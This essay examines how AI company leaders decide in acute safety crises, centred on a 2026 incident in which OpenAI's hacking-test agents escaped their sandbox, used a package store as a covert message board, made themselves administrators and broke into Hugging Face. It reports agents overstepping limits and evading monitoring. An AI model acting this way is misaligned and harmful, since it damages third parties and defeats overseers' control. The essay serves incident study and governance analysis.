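# How AI company leaders decide in an acute safety crisis

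## What counts as an acute safety crisis and what leaders must decide

An artificial intelligence (AI) company faces an acute safety crisis when a model's capability or behaviour threatens serious harm, time is short and the facts are uncertain. A few executives and board members then have hours or days to decide whether to stop the activity, contain it, tell outsiders about it or let it continue. In July 2026, for example, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

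The companies that face these decisions build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The company sets these numbers in a training run, which can use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and saves copies called checkpoints along the way. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so the company has to protect the weights from theft.

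An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes one that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI runs it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no open route to the internet. The company also switches off certain safeguards so that the score reflects the model's full ability, which can make the model more dangerous during the test.

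Internal deployment means a company uses a model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments, without offering it to the public. A model can cause harm without being released. The model behind most of the July 2026 intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell or publish.

### Threat, time and uncertainty

The definition above comes from research on governments and disasters. *The Crisis Approach* (Boin and 't Hart, 2007) uses a 1989 definition by Rosenthal, Charles and 't Hart, in which a crisis is a serious threat to a system's basic structures or fundamental values that forces people to make vital decisions under time pressure and in highly uncertain circumstances. The time pressure condition excludes slow problems such as climate change or pension deficits, however grave. The uncertainty can be about what is happening, what will happen next and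 what each possible response would do. *Crisis Management* (2014), in the International Encyclopedia of Peace, gives the same three conditions of threat, time pressure and uncertainty.

An older definition differs by including surprise. In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, the political scientist Charles Hermann (1969) defined a crisis by a threat to high-priority goals, a short time for response and surprise. He treated each as a scale and combined the extremes of the three scales into eight types of situation, one of which is crisis. If leaders have anticipated the same threat, he calls the situation "reflexive": they use a plan they already have, and they act faster than in a crisis but with little chance to consider major alternatives. His example was the American response to China's shelling of the islands of Quemoy and Matsu in 1958, which largely followed decisions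 made several years earlier.

Whether a crisis is defined by surprise or by uncertainty matters for AI companies, because they have been predicting dangerous models for years. A company whose model passes a danger level described in its own policy can hardly claim surprise, so on Hermann's definition it may not be in a crisis. Its leaders may still not know whether the test result is right or what the model could do outside the laboratory. Uncertainty is the better criterion here because their difficulty is having to act before they know. Surprise is still worth tracking as a separate influence. Margaret Hermann and Bruce Dayton (2014), in *Transboundary Crises Through the Eyes of Policymakers*, examined 81 cases and found that the urgency and surprise policymakers perceived helped to shape how they made decisions.

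Charles Hermann defined "short time" by how long leaders have before the situation changes and they face a different choice. President Truman took about five days in June 1950 to commit ground troops to Korea, as the South Korean army collapsed. President Kennedy had about a week in 1962 before announcing a blockade of Cuba, and the real deadline was when Soviet missiles there became ready to fire. For an AI company, the equivalent might be when a model's weights leave the company's systems, or when someone uses a stolen password.

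Routine release decisions fall elsewhere in the cube. The stakes may be just as high, but the company knows the question is coming and largely sets its own deadline. Hermann called such situations deliberative, and expected many departments to take part, commit to rival positions and bargain hard. These decisions can also go wrong. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, reports sworn testimony by Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, that Altman, the chief executive, wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. That dispute is about a standing procedure. A release decision becomes an acute crisis when a test result overturns what the company believed about the model days before launch.

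Most of these definitions depend on what the people in charge perceive, and people often disagree about whether a crisis exists. A threat can be real and urgent while nobody with authority treats it as one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that three weeks before OpenAI began shutting down its tests in July 2026, on-call staff traced an alert to the models under evaluation and decided the run could continue. Hermann argued that observers can also measure the traits directly, by asking how far events obstruct important goals, how soon the situation will change and whether anyone has planned for it. By those measures, an acute safety crisis can begin before the company recognises it.

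### A capability found in testing, and an incident under way

Some AI crises begin when an evaluation shows that a model can do something dangerous, such as break into well-defended networks, before anyone has been harmed. This still counts as a crisis, because Boin and 't Hart define a disaster as a crisis with a devastating ending, and many crises end without one. Leaders then argue mostly about whether the test was sound and whether the result crosses a line the company drew earlier. Many developers have drawn such lines in "if-then commitments", which require certain safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) say these commitments establish who acts and how without anyone having to predict when action will be needed. They also point out that published thresholds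 differ substantially between developers, that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one, and that disagreement on this can block action. The time pressure in these cases comes from a launch date, a competitor, or staff who already use the model every day.

In an incident, the model or someone using it is already doing damage. Leaders need to know what the model or user has accessed and taken, and who else is affected, but they don't control how much time they have. Some of what they need may also be outside their control. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers, and ask who would detect it, which government agency would be responsible and what legal powers could force a shutdown. In that case, a chief executive could order the company's own machines shut down, but not the cloud provider's.

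Taking a day to repeat a test often does little harm in the first situation but may do great harm in the second, so it helps leaders to know which one they are in. They can also face both at once. OpenAI's July 2026 crisis grew out of an evaluation meant to measure hacking ability, and after containing the intrusion, leaders still had to decide what to do with a model that had just shown it could carry one out.

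### The choices and what they cost

After the incident, OpenAI committed to clarifying who decides whether to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose containment, notify affected parties and approve a return to normal. When the crisis involves a dangerous capability, leaders must also decide whether to withhold a release. Companies say little about the drawbacks of these choices. In its public disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity" but gave no figure. The drawbacks in the table mostly follow from what each action involves.

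| Choice | What it costs | Whether leaders can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a test or training run | Idle hardware, staff time, a delayed schedule | Largely: engineers can repeat a test, or resume training from a checkpoint |
| Lock down the weights | Researchers lose the model, including those who need it to study the failure | Yes, while the company keeps a copy and the keys to it; deleting every copy is final |
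| Withhold a release | Revenue, ground lost to rivals, benefits that users go without | Yes: the company can release later |
| Tell affected parties or government | Reputation, legal exposure, the risk of alerting attackers to an unrepaired flaw | No: nobody can take the information back |
| Restart | Little at first; if the repair is incomplete, the harm resumes | The restart, yes; harm done in the meantime, often not |

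Stopping can take several steps. On 19 July 2026 a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI's responders began stopping the active test runs at 17:37. By the next day they had blocked new ones. On 25 July the company halted all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. Each step covered more of the company's work than the last and needed someone willing to accept greater disruption. Stopping also doesn't undo what a model has left behind, so responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

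A company locks down model weights because it cannot recall them once they escape. The lockdown depends on knowing where every copy is. OpenAI had locked the weights of the prototype's model family by 23 July, then found one more checkpoint and shut it down on 29 July.

The July incident offers no evidence about withheld releases, because OpenAI had no plan to release the prototype. Mengesha and colleagues expect that commercial pressure to keep pace with rivals will override voluntary restraint unless an outside party verifies and enforces that restraint. In any case, releasing a model is harder to reverse than withholding it. A company that withholds a model can still release it later. If it has offered the model as an online service, it can withdraw the service but cannot undo the uses people have already made of it, and if it has published the weights, it cannot recall them.

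Telling others is the hardest choice to reverse, but it can also bring in information. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials that OpenAI's responders had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after a break-in, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had been looking at different sides of the same intrusion. Some governments now require companies to report serious incidents, so part of this decision is no longer up to leaders.

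The decision to restart deserves more scrutiny than it tends to get, because by then people want to go back to work. OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline on 5 July, fixed the problems it had found and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. On 8 July models reached the public internet through a separate flaw, and the intrusion at Hugging Face followed within days. After the second shutdown, OpenAI approved restarts one workload at a time.

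When the facts are unclear, stopping early is on balance the better choice, because a late stop may allow irreparable harm, while the company can mostly recover the time and money lost to a needless one. But staff who see work halted over every odd signal will learn to discount the signals, and abruptly switching off a model that customers depend on can also do damage. Hermann also expected crisis decisions to go to extremes, towards overreaction as well as underreaction. Whatever its merits, though, continuing is the default, because it doesn't require anyone to make a decision.

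### From first notice to restart

A crisis decision has eight steps. A person or monitoring tool detects a problem, and someone escalates the warning to a person with more authority to act on it. Leaders convene, interpret the evidence and choose among the options above. Engineers carry out the choice, the company discloses what happened, and finally someone approves a restart. The process can fail at any step. For example, a correct warning may never leave the on-call team, and a sound order to shut a model down achieves little if engineers do not know where it is running.

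Real cases don't follow this order. OpenAI's responders were stopping test runs on 19 July, before anyone had linked the alert to Hugging Face. They found the link on 20 July, and the company went public a day later, when its investigation was far from finished. The company then went through the cycle of choosing, acting and reinterpreting several more times. Someone quite junior may also make the first decision, since anyone who looks at an alert and lets the work continue has made one, and executives may only hear about it afterwards.

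### What the evidence consists of

Outsiders can see the start and end of this sequence much better than the middle, when leaders discuss and decide. Searches for public minutes or recordings of a crisis meeting at an AI company have found none, though leaked audio or hearing transcripts may contain some. Outsiders have to rely on company reports, testimony and journalism.

OpenAI's technical report is unusually detailed and dates many of the models' actions to the minute. It is the company's account of its own failure, although outside specialists checked key findings. The report focuses on technical lessons, and OpenAI says it is reviewing its handling of such incidents separately. The report records when responders stopped the tests but very little about who argued for what.

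The best source on how leaders act under pressure is Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026. It produced evidence about the five days in November 2023 when the board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists early exhibits, which are largely emails, text messages and corporate documents. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes the removal document that four directors signed and 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours as the board worked to install another chief executive. GeekWire reports another thread in which Altman and Microsoft's leaders weighed candidates for a new board. This evidence is the closest available to a live record, and it comes from people passing messages in and out of the discussion.

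It also concerns a different sort of crisis, in which no dangerous model was out of control. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified that the dismissal had "no one single cause" and arose from a pattern involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. The episode can show how authority and loyalty work in such a company, but not how its leaders weigh a technical threat. The witnesses were recalling events more than two years old, with reputations at stake, and the documents sometimes complicate their accounts. For example, Murati's complaints had helped persuade the board, but her signature came first on the staff letter protesting against the dismissal.

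Hermann complained in 1969 that research on international crises consisted of detailed histories of single cases, which did not add up to general knowledge. Research on AI companies has barely begun to produce even such histories. Most of what anyone can say about how their leaders will decide is inferred from government records of nuclear crises, experiments on groups, accident inquiries and studies of organizations that run hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. These settings differ from an AI company in ways that could matter. For example, Kennedy did not answer to shareholders, and volunteers in an experiment know that a bad choice will not cause serious harm.

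## How warnings reach the leaders, or fail to

About 54 days before OpenAI began stopping the tests behind the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, some of its employees saw a model using an improvised message board and models reaching the internet against the rules. When OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in early July after a security incident, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board.

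The models were running as agents, copies of a model that each receive a task and some tools and then work alone for long periods. Most were supposed to be isolated from one another. To let them install software, OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a package store it hosted itself so that their sandboxes would not need the internet. On 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, and the agents began using the store to exchange messages.

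### The dates and the decisions

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The last column counts days from 11 July, when the agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI did | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The work went on | −46 |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | −14 |
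| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the package store, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Security staff opened an incident and began repairs | −7 to −6 |
| 7 July | The repaired store was running | Evaluations resumed | −4 |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody noticed | 0 to +2 |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected | +5 to +6 |
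| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Responders began stopping the test runs | +8 |
| 20–21 July | Responders found the link to Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face, then the public | +9 to +10 |
| 23–25 July | The investigation continued | OpenAI locked down the model's weights, then halted all training and use of it | +12 to +14 |

The team that saw the first signs in late May had the earliest chance to act. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, counts this episode among the weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings. Neither document names the team or says whom it told. The team may have had no authority to stop anything, but it could have reported what it saw to someone who did.

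By 27 June responders had traced a scan of the internal network, flagged by a monitoring tool, to ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation. They had also found that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then "advised" that the run need not stop. That word suggests that somebody else, perhaps the researchers running the evaluation, had the final say, or that nobody made a formal decision. Agents had made themselves administrators of the store the day before. The responders seem to have missed this, because according to the report they found the evidence only on 5 July.

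Between 5 and 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response could have kept the evaluations off with no consequence beyond further delay, because the store was already offline. Their staff opened the incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt store running by 01:16 the next morning. They blocked the route by which agents had taken control and removed the password that the agents had been sharing. The rebuild also wiped the message board. According to OpenAI, neither the board's existence nor the significance of the agents' messages was apparent to these leaders at the time, although on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier.

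The model that later drove the intrusion had been in training while the message board was open, and OpenAI thinks this probably made it more likely to use the store that way again. Rebuilding the server could not change what the model had learned. A leader who knew about the board would have had a reason to ask whether the model itself was safe to run, which might have taken weeks to answer. Instead the evaluations resumed, and by the afternoon of 8 July the agents had a new message board.

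Nobody at OpenAI noticed the incident between 8 and 13 July, so nobody there had a decision to make. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that OpenAI asked to study the incident, identified 1,200 agents that had used the message board and 70,000 messages between them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). About 700 of those agents joined the attack. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, but did not run them on these evaluations.

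Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an "autonomous AI agent system" had attacked it. OpenAI says it first contacted Hugging Face the next day, as an ordinary customer. The Decoder's summary of a Reuters timeline puts the companies' first communication around 20 July, by which time Hugging Face had brought in the FBI. Both accounts may be right if the contact on 17 July was a routine query. Someone at OpenAI who knew about the events of May and June might have read the announcement and wondered about a connection, but few people knew about those events.

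By 19 July, agents had moved on to attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and a monitoring tool raised an alert. OpenAI describes this activity as separate from the Hugging Face intrusion, so it learned the truth about the intrusion partly by luck. It would probably have done so eventually, since Hugging Face's investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server. Once people recognized the problem, reporting up the chain worked far better, and teams across the company regularly updated executives.

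The number of days OpenAI lost depends on which decision is considered the mistake. It lost 46 days before the break-in began if the count starts in late May, but only four if it starts at the restart. The fairest count is probably the 14 days from 27 June, because by then responders had identified the evaluation and the message board and could have asked for a stop. After the break-in began, OpenAI lost another eight days before it knew that anything was wrong.

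At least one warning reached OpenAI's senior executives. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed them months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees say no new security measures followed. Marcus is a harsh critic of the company, and the employees spoke anonymously, but the *Times* had seen the messages. The employees were complaining about monitoring in general and had not predicted this attack, though OpenAI later conceded that its best monitors had not covered these evaluations. A better route to the leaders would not have helped here, because they had already read the warning.

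### Why warnings stall

OpenAI has said little about why its staff let the work continue, so any explanation is partly inference. The best-supported one is that the problem belonged to no single team. To a security engineer, the events of 5 July looked like a hijacked server, which is normally fixed by closing the hole, changing the passwords and rebuilding the machine. An alignment researcher, whose job is to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, would have been more struck that agents with separate tasks had begun to cooperate. OpenAI concedes that this kind of behaviour does not always fit its categories for safety or security incidents. The security team could therefore do its own job competently without examining the agents' cooperation.

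Each sign also looked minor on its own. A note asking for a missing file is easy to dismiss, and an overloaded server is an everyday fault. Models that cheat on their tests were so familiar that OpenAI calls the effort against them "constant". The link between the June alert and ExploitGym may even have reassured people, since a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. This may partly be what Diane Vaughan calls normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs because no disaster has followed. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) advises companies to combine their records across agents and sessions, because some activity looks suspicious only when staff see it together.

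A third difficulty is that the person on call bears much of the cost of stopping. Suppose an alert has a probability *p* of being serious. A needless stop costs *C*, and ignoring a serious alert does harm *H*. Stopping is then the better choice when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If the harm would be 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the company should stop once the probability of harm reaches 1%. But the person on call may weigh the two outcomes differently. A needless stop annoys colleagues the next morning, and they know whom to blame. The harm from a missed alert may fall on another company weeks later, and several other people will have seen the same signs. If a missed alert would be only three times as bad for the responder as a needless stop, the same formula puts the threshold at 25%. These figures are invented, and nothing published shows that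 the staff on call on 27 June reasoned this way. The emails that the *Times* saw do suggest that delay was unwelcome at OpenAI.

OpenAI was evidently willing to let its own work slow down when its staff saw a model's failures as a safety problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes another unreleased model that some staff were using for long tasks. OpenAI paused access to it after it failed in new ways that the company's tests had not caught. An employee who posts as roon, quoted on the blog thezvi, called it a "well loved system" and said that taking it down had slowed the company's work.

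By the same formula, staff should pass on many warnings that do not justify a stop. Telling a senior colleague takes a few minutes, so it is worth doing even when the chance of trouble is tiny. Staff at OpenAI seem to have treated whether to stop the run and whether to pass on the warning as a single decision. They decided that the run could continue, and what they had learned about the message board did not reach the people who needed it a week later.

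### How disasters incubate

The British sociologist Barry Turner described much the same pattern in the 1970s. He began with the official inquiries into three disasters, and drew on 84 British accident reports for his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). Turner argued that an organization starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and with precautions based on those beliefs. Then, in what he called the incubation period, events that contradict the beliefs pile up, but people overlook or misread them until something happens that nobody can explain away.

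Turner gave several reasons why these events go unnoticed. People hold wrong assumptions and are reluctant to fear the worst, the relevant information is scattered among individuals and departments, and precautions fall out of date as conditions change. Each has some counterpart in the OpenAI case. The accepted belief was that the sandbox isolated the models, but agents' actions contradicted it for 68 days, from the first note on 12 May to the alert on 19 July. OpenAI had designed its controls around its understanding of the threat at the time, and the models had since become capable of more than it had anticipated.

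Turner's idea of a decoy fits the OpenAI case especially well. He noticed that before a disaster, people had often dealt with a clearly defined problem that drew their attention from a vaguer and more dangerous one. One of his cases was Aberfan in Wales, where a tip of colliery waste slid onto the village in 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Residents had worried about one type of fine waste on the tip and felt reassured when it was no longer dumped there, but the tip was still unstable. At OpenAI, the clearly defined problem was the hijacked package store. Staff solved it within hours, which made it easier to go back to work with the same models.

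Incubation theory, though, explains disasters better than it predicts them. Turner read reports on organizations that had suffered disasters. Many organizations that avoided disaster must also have scattered information, outdated precautions and a backlog of odd events, but nobody holds inquiries into them. Leaders can learn from his work what sort of thing to look for, but not how often an ignored anomaly leads to serious harm. Without that figure, it is hard to say how badly the staff of 27 June misjudged their anomaly.

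### Would the warnings have stood out at the time?

Anyone reading the dates in order already knows the outcome, which can bias their judgment. In a 1975 study of this hindsight bias, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how the event had turned out. Those who knew an outcome rated it as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts in the account they considered relevant. This should make us cautious about the harsher verdicts on OpenAI. For example, Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted by IANS, had the whole timeline in front of him when he said the failure to add monitoring after the first attacks on the package store was "nothing short of negligence".

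Roberta Wohlstetter made a related argument about intelligence in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American officials were reading Japan's diplomatic codes in 1941 and had many signs that war was coming. Wohlstetter called the useful signs signals and the irrelevant or misleading ones noise, and argued that the signals stood out only after the attack. Much of what officials saw pointed to other targets, and no attack had followed earlier alerts. On the morning of the attack, two radar operators in Hawaii reported an unusually large group of aircraft. Like the responders who traced an alert to a hacking test, the officer on duty had a harmless explanation. He was expecting American bombers, and he told the operators not to worry.

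OpenAI's report does not give the number of similar alerts that had turned out to be harmless, which is needed to judge the decision of 27 June fairly. The nearest figures are for a different system, OpenAI's internal coding agents. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that OpenAI's monitors checked tens of millions of these agents' runs in five months. About 1,000 runs, or six or seven a day, raised a moderate alert that needed human review, and none raised an alert at the highest level. Many of the moderate alerts came from deliberate tests. A rule to stop work for every moderate alert would soon have been abandoned. But the same kind of alert probably deserves more attention when it comes from hacking agents running with reduced safeguards than when it comes from coding agents.

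Disclosures by other companies suggest that the risk during testing was higher than people had assumed. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during testing before release. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* says the OpenAI incident prompted these admissions. The two companies may have reviewed their past tests after the incident, or they may have already known and only then decided to speak. In either case, a rival's disclosure seems to have prompted action that their own warnings had not. Three companies is a small sample, and it leaves out every test in which nothing happened, but it makes the OpenAI case look less like an isolated one.

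Allowing for hindsight bias, the failure to pass the information on is harder to excuse than the failure to stop the run. A failed precaution is worth reporting even if nobody can say what will follow. Nobody on call in June could have been expected to foresee an attack on Hugging Face, but what they had found already broke the rules of the test. The agents were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The late-May team had likewise seen agents on the internet, which OpenAI had forbidden.

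OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in its summary of the same date it wrote that they "should" have. The first wording leaves open whether anyone made a mistake. Outsiders cannot settle the question, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Forlini reports. The decisions of late May and 27 June fall outside that period, and the public knows about them mainly from OpenAI.

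The proposed remedy may also look better in hindsight than it is. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But it also says it improved its monitoring during the investigation, using what it had learned about these behaviours, and the improved monitors may do worse on the next incident. A day's warning would also have been enough only if whoever received the page had taken it more seriously than the responders took the June alert.

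### What OpenAI changed

In August OpenAI said it was adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended, to its existing plan for safety incidents. The protocol will specify which behaviours staff must escalate and how severe each one is. OpenAI's examples are trying to get round a boundary, coordinating with other agents without authorization, and bypassing another company's security controls. Two of these were visible on 27 June. Under such a rule, the staff on call would not have had to decide whether the message board was important enough to mention.

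The protocol also lists the teams that must join a response, so that security staff do not handle an alignment problem alone, and it is meant to settle who decides when to stop, notify others and restart. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and whoever receives the page may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause it if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. This makes stopping somewhat less risky for the responder personally, since following a rule is easier to defend than following a hunch.

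In September, OpenAI made further changes. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report a new process for staff to raise safety issues internally. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment, and comes with reports on six cases from the previous six months. Publishing less serious cases could in time supply some of the missing evidence about how often odd behaviour turns out to be harmless, but only if OpenAI also counts the harmless cases.

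OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. The Chinese-language report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the details. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The senior leader of a run is directly responsible for how the company handles any incident, and this counts in performance reviews.

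The last of these measures changes the incentives most. It gives a senior person a reason to want bad news early, whereas previously the pressure seems to have come mostly from the release schedule. It could backfire if leaders whose reviews suffer from incidents become slow to call something an incident. The vetoes help only with problems that the reviewers hear about. In July the leaders could have kept the evaluations off, but they lacked the information that might have led them to do so.

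Automatic stops depend less on anyone's judgement. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the measures that OpenAI announced on 18 November. Work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and research systems must halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If an automatic stop had covered the agents' work in late May, it might have interrupted the chain at the first sighting, without anyone having to convince a superior. Access that the monitors missed would not have triggered it.

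Most of these rules are closely modelled on the incident that prompted them, and there is no public record yet of how they work in a new one. Searches found no published findings from OpenAI's separate review of how it handled the early signs, so it is still unclear why the June responders judged as they did, or how far they passed on what they knew about the message board.

The reforms also rely on employees' willingness to raise an alarm, and an episode that autumn may have reduced it. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October, including two who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One of those two, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact and says the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says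 the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and it has not linked the dismissals to METR or to the incident. The three deny wrongdoing and wrote in an open letter that talk about the firings was making current employees "afraid to speak" up. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it cannot publish. But colleagues who don't know the grounds have to guess what is safe to report and to whom, and some will keep quiet.

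## Who has the authority to decide, and whether it holds

A warning helps only if someone who receives it can order a stop and have the order obeyed. AI companies have written rules about who may give such orders, but the rules have been a poor guide to who prevails. In November 2023 OpenAI's board had to reverse a decision within five days, though the decision was plainly within its legal powers. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, using a legal power that at least one specialist thought doubtful.

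### Three kinds of decision unit

In governments, too, signing an order often does not settle the matter. The political scientist Margaret Hermann and her colleagues use the term "decision unit" for whoever can commit the organization and make the commitment hold. They distinguish three kinds: a person, a group and a coalition.

A predominant leader can choose alone, so a prediction depends mostly on that person's beliefs and openness to advice. Some leaders know what they want and look for ways to get it. Others first find out what the people around them will accept, so predicting their decisions requires studying those people as well.

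A single group is one body whose members decide together, such as a cabinet or a board. *Resolve, Accept or Avoid*, by Charles Hermann, Stein and colleagues, examines how such a group handles conflict. Members whose first loyalty is to the group tend to avoid disagreement and settle early on one option, as in groupthink. When members are more loyal to outside departments or constituencies, the voting rule matters more. A group that needs unanimity must work through its differences or stall, while one that votes can go ahead over a minority's objections.

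A coalition consists of separate actors, none of which can commit the organization alone. It is usually expected to deadlock or reach a small compromise, because any actor whose cooperation is essential can block the rest. But if the actors have no agreed rules for bargaining, each may act independently, and the result can be extreme.

For an AI company, this suggests that a chief executive with undisputed control can stop a model fastest, and can also most easily refuse to. With a coalition, a lot depends on which decisions need everyone's consent, because any one member can prevent a launch that requires it, or keep a model running if a shutdown requires it.

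The evidence for the framework is modest. *People and Processes in Foreign Policymaking* (Beasley, 2001) describes 65 foreign policy cases, of which 26 had a predominant leader, 24 a single group and 15 a coalition. Graduate students did the case studies, and because the researchers wanted examples of all three kinds, the proportions do not show how common each is. The decision unit is also easier to identify once the outcome is known, and during a crisis people can be wrong about which kind of unit they belong to.

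### Who can formally stop a model

On-call staff at OpenAI are now allowed to stop an experiment themselves, but more senior bodies matter when someone wants to overrule that stop, prolong it or extend it to a release.

| Company | Who decides | Who can intervene from above |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The Safety and Security Committee; the nonprofit that appoints the directors |
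| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of it |
| Google DeepMind | Management, with internal safety councils | Alphabet's chief executive and board |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a committee of leaders from across the company. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's April 2025 policy on severe risks, the group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership approves or rejects them. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2025) also said this committee has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

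Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its business has been a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose) controlled by a nonprofit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that had opposed the restructuring plans, summarises the terms. Only the nonprofit can appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. The corporation must consider only its mission when making safety and security decisions, and the committee, which belongs to the nonprofit, can require the corporation to reduce a risk.

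The committee gets much of its information from company staff. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an employee who had been at the company for five years chaired the advisory group in 2025, and the group's leaders serve rotating one-year terms. Rotation brings in fresh views, but a leader who will soon return to an ordinary job under the same executives may hesitate to oppose them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 the company disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

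These arrangements fit releases better than accidents in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, applies to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only where a model might get around human oversight. The Preparedness Framework also covers models still in development, but requires safeguards at that stage only for those at its highest danger level. The model in the July 2026 incident was a research prototype, so it is unclear whether either document would have brought in the committee before the intrusion.

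OpenAI has held back a model it could have sold. In September 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had chosen not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar". A month earlier, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) had reported that OpenAI was slowing development and releases over security and alignment concerns. These decisions were commercially costly, and they suggest that such a company will sometimes hold back. But OpenAI presented them as its own choices, so they do not show what would happen if the committee said no and the chief executive wanted to go ahead.

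Anthropic's rules for dangerous capabilities are called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the 2025 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether a model could proceed. They had to inform the board and the trust but did not need their consent. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, became the officer in 2024. He knows the technology and has the standing to argue with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, but he is not an outsider.

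The Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from daily decisions. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company, who select and remove some of its directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* reports that when Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it could elect one of five directors, rising over time to three, and was to receive advance notice of certain major board actions. With these powers, the trustees could get a model switched off only by persuading or replacing directors, who would then have to instruct or dismiss the chief executive. That could take longer than the crisis.

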